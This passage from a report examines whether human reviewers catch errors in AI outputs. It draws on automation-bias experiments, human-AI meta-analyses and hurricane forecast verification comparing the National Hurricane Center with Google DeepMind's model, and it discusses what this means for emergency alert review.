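Studies with more participants had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes face-matching experiments in which performance also fell steeply when the AI was wrong.

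These experiments may underestimate how well reviewers catch errors in real emergencies, because mistakes in the experiments hurt nobody. The face-matching paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that participants may have agreed with the AI because they had little incentive to look harder. An emergency manager about to tell a town to evacuate has a strong incentive to check the AI's output, but perhaps less when approving a damage summary after dozens of others that day.

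### Do people and AI do better together?

An agency also needs to know whether review improves results overall when most AI outputs are already right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

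The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Based on performance alone, it would usually have been better to use only the person or only the AI.

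The result depended heavily on whether the AI or the people performed better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations relative to the people alone. One set of experiments shows both patterns.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
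|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, review should work well for an AI-drafted alert, because a duty officer with the official forecast open can get the facts right more reliably than the model that wrote the draft. Review should work less well when a forecaster has to correct a model with a better record than their own.

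About 85 percent of the results concerned choices from a fixed set of options. In the few tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combining people and AI seemed to help slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. The experiments varied enormously, so the averages are a poor guide to results in any particular office.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage,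 so some of the data may be wrong.

Both comparisons are relevant to agencies. Where the law or the public requires an official to decide, the AI cannot act alone, so the relevant measure is the gain over unaided people. The 2026 analysis also links better results to having people and AI handle different parts of a task, but it does not establish that this division caused the improvement. For an alert, software could check the length and compare the numbers with the forecast while the officer decides whether the instructions make sense for the town.

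### People checking text from language models

Studies have found that doctors can trust language models too much or too little. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial of diagnosis in which doctors followed a language model's advice even when it was wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial with the opposite problem. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained little from its better answers.

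Beliefs about who wrote a text also affect how people review it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of scientific writing, found that the number of edits experts made depended on whether they were told that a person or an AI had written the text. The paper also cites experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written, even when the labels were false. A supervisor may therefore edit a draft differently if they know that a colleague used a chatbot, even though the errors are the same.

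The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

The best evidence for human review comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the doctors were not copying wholesale, but it would not reveal a doctor who accepted one wrong sentence in a hundred, which is the kind of lapse that matters most in an emergency alert.

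None of these tasks matches a duty officer's job of comparing a short draft with an official forecast and noticing what is false or missing, so a county would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors.

### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

Hurricane forecasts allow a comparison of AI with experts when the stakes are real. In 2025, Google DeepMind's model was the strongest competitor to the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The table gives the average errors for the Atlantic from the verification report by Cangialosi and colleagues. The DeepMind figures are for the model's ensemble mean.

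| Lead time | Track error, official (nautical miles) | Track error, DeepMind (nautical miles) | Intensity error, official (knots) | Intensity error, DeepMind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 36 hours | 41.9 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 60 hours | 62.2 | 50.8 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
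| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

DeepMind's track errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead. The two were nearly equal at four days, and the official forecast was slightly better at five. Neither was clearly better on intensity. The track comparison covers 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at five days, and it leaves out the season's first two storms, which occurred before DeepMind's model was available.

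In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage in track forecasts appeared later and was larger. Its track errors were almost no different on the first day, but were 27 percent smaller at four days and 22 percent smaller at five. The official intensity forecasts were better at every lead time, by 2.5 knots at five days.

DeepMind's track forecasts remained more accurate than the official ones in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30 percent smaller across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and one of the corrected consensus aids was more accurate than both. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate in mid-October.

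Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The National Hurricane Center's official forecast was better on the storm's strength. The 2026 figures are all preliminary, and the Atlantic sample is small. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there, and only Isaias became a hurricane.

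### What forecasters add

These results count against the forecasters' track predictions. Their average error would have been smaller at most lead times if they had copied DeepMind's track in every forecast. They could not have known this in advance in 2025, because the model was new, but they had less of an excuse in 2026.

But average error in position and wind speed covers only part of the job. Forecasters seem to do best on the most dangerous storms. A storm undergoes rapid intensification when its maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours, which can turn a modest threat into a catastrophe overnight. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, scored forecasts of these episodes by the critical success index, which is

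hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The official forecasts had a higher index than every model available in real time, including DeepMind's, and caught a larger share of the episodes. During Hurricane Melissa, they predicted intensity more accurately than any model at nearly every lead time and gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a landfall at Category 5, the highest on the scale.

This evidence is limited because the index covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it leaves out false alarms. One of the largest intensity errors of 2025 was for Jerry, which did not strengthen as the Center had predicted. Still, the official intensity forecasts were also competitive across all storms, so the forecasters' success with Melissa does not seem to have come from exaggerating every threat.

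Forecasters also keep their forecasts steady. Models can shift sharply from one run to the next, and the Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid passing every jump on to the public. A county that orders an evacuation on one run and cancels it on the next will lose time and probably trust. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a smaller average track error than the official forecast, but its predictions swung back and forth before settling. The official forecast moved east gradually, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought it had converged on the right track sooner. But when a sudden shift in the model is right, adjusting gradually leaves the public with an outdated forecast for longer.

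Residents can't tell from the position of a storm's centre what will happen to them. Michael Brennan, who directs the Center, told Meszaros that forecasters translate the forecast into hazards, which are what people need to pay attention to. Two forecasts with the same track error may lead to very different storm surge warnings, for example if they put the storm on opposite sides of a shallow bay. Verification of track and intensity doesn't measure whether forecasters got those warnings right.

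A weather service would have to save both a model's output and the forecaster's edited version, then score both, to find out whether forecasters improve the model's forecasts. Existing evaluations mostly test the models. Forecasters at Germany's weather service, for instance, have compared the AI model AICON with other systems in their daily work since September 2025. *AICON* (2026) uses their judgements to assess the model's strengths and limitations, but does not count how many of its errors they caught.

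### Workload and staffing

Time pressure seems to make review worse, but the evidence does not support a precise figure such as the fall from 80 to 50 percent in the example of the 500 drafts. In the pathology experiment, experts abandoned correct judgements about as often under time pressure as without it, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Norwegian dispatchers said that when their workload was heavy, they felt they had to keep each call short because their centres were required to answer 90 percent of calls within ten seconds. They asked fewer questions about medical history and had less chance to consult a colleague or the physician on call. An earlier study in Oslo found that when the centre failed to identify a stroke, the median assessment lasted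 only 55 seconds. The interviews cannot show that the workload caused the mistakes, but they suggest that reviewers have less access to second opinions when they most need them.

Defenders of review can respond by calling for more staff. If two people each catch 80 percent of errors independently, on average fewer than one of the 20 wrong drafts gets past both (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8). In practice, a second reader adds little if both miss the same plausible mistakes, as they may. The second reader is therefore most useful when their knowledge differs from the first reader's, as when a meteorologist and an emergency manager review the same draft.

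### Expertise

Experience only partly protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reported a stronger effect in a simulation that used a language model's estimates of breast-cancer risk. Residents at the higher of two training levels had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. Only 20 residents took part, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

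Defenders of human review reply that many experiments test people who don't normally do the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine tested either online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks outside their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work, as they did in all four studies without bias.

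This supports relying on forecasters and experienced emergency managers as reviewers. It is less reassuring for an office with one employee, who may be an expert on shelters and evacuation routes but know little about sting jets or Vietnamese.

### Access to the source

According to the review of medical education, users are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is hard to verify. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations of how an AI reached its answer increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because they made checking the answer much easier than solving the problem unaided.

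Many experiments give reviewers no source to check against. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways to help people rely on language models appropriately, showed participants fixed advice and told them not to consult outside resources. Such experiments probably understate how many wrong dates, places and heights a duty officer would catch with the official forecast on the same screen. An office can make these checks easier by placing the source passage next to each sentence of the draft and making a correction as quick as an approval. None of this helps an officer who can't read the language of a translation, or a forecaster who can't check a prediction until the next day's weather arrives.

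### Judging before seeing the output

According to studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. The face-matching researchers consider this evidence preliminary. Deciding first also does not fully prevent over-reliance, since the pathologists gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements.

Before opening a draft alert, the officer could write down the hazard, place, time and instruction from the forecast. This takes about a minute and gives the officer a list to check for omissions. The same method could make a forecast worse, because a forecaster who commits to a track before looking at a more accurate model may move too little towards it afterwards. The counterargument is that a forecaster who always starts from the model will rarely discover that it is wrong.

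### Warnings and planted errors

Telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes is easy but seems to achieve little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of coloured cells with help from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. People working without the AI made errors on 4 percent of the images of that type. Those using it made errors on 35 percent, or 32 percent if they had been warned that the AI could be wrong. The warning had more effect when the AI's users later worked without it. Those who had been warned made errors on 15 percent of these images, compared with 24 percent for those who had not.

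Planted test errors might work better because reviewers would encounter mistakes instead of only hearing about them. At an error rate of 4 percent, a reviewer sees 24 good drafts for every bad one and learns to expect good drafts. Airport security services face a similar problem and insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to keep screeners alert. The case for planting errors in AI-written alerts is still mainly theoretical, and agencies would need to test whether reviewers become more vigilant or merely learn to recognise the planted errors.

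Even if planted errors did not improve vigilance, they would let an agency measure its catch rate, a figure that most defenders and critics of review lack. The measurement needs a fair number of cases. If an officer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. The planted errors should include omissions and mistaken requests as well as wrong numbers, and the exercise should run on a system that cannot send real alerts.
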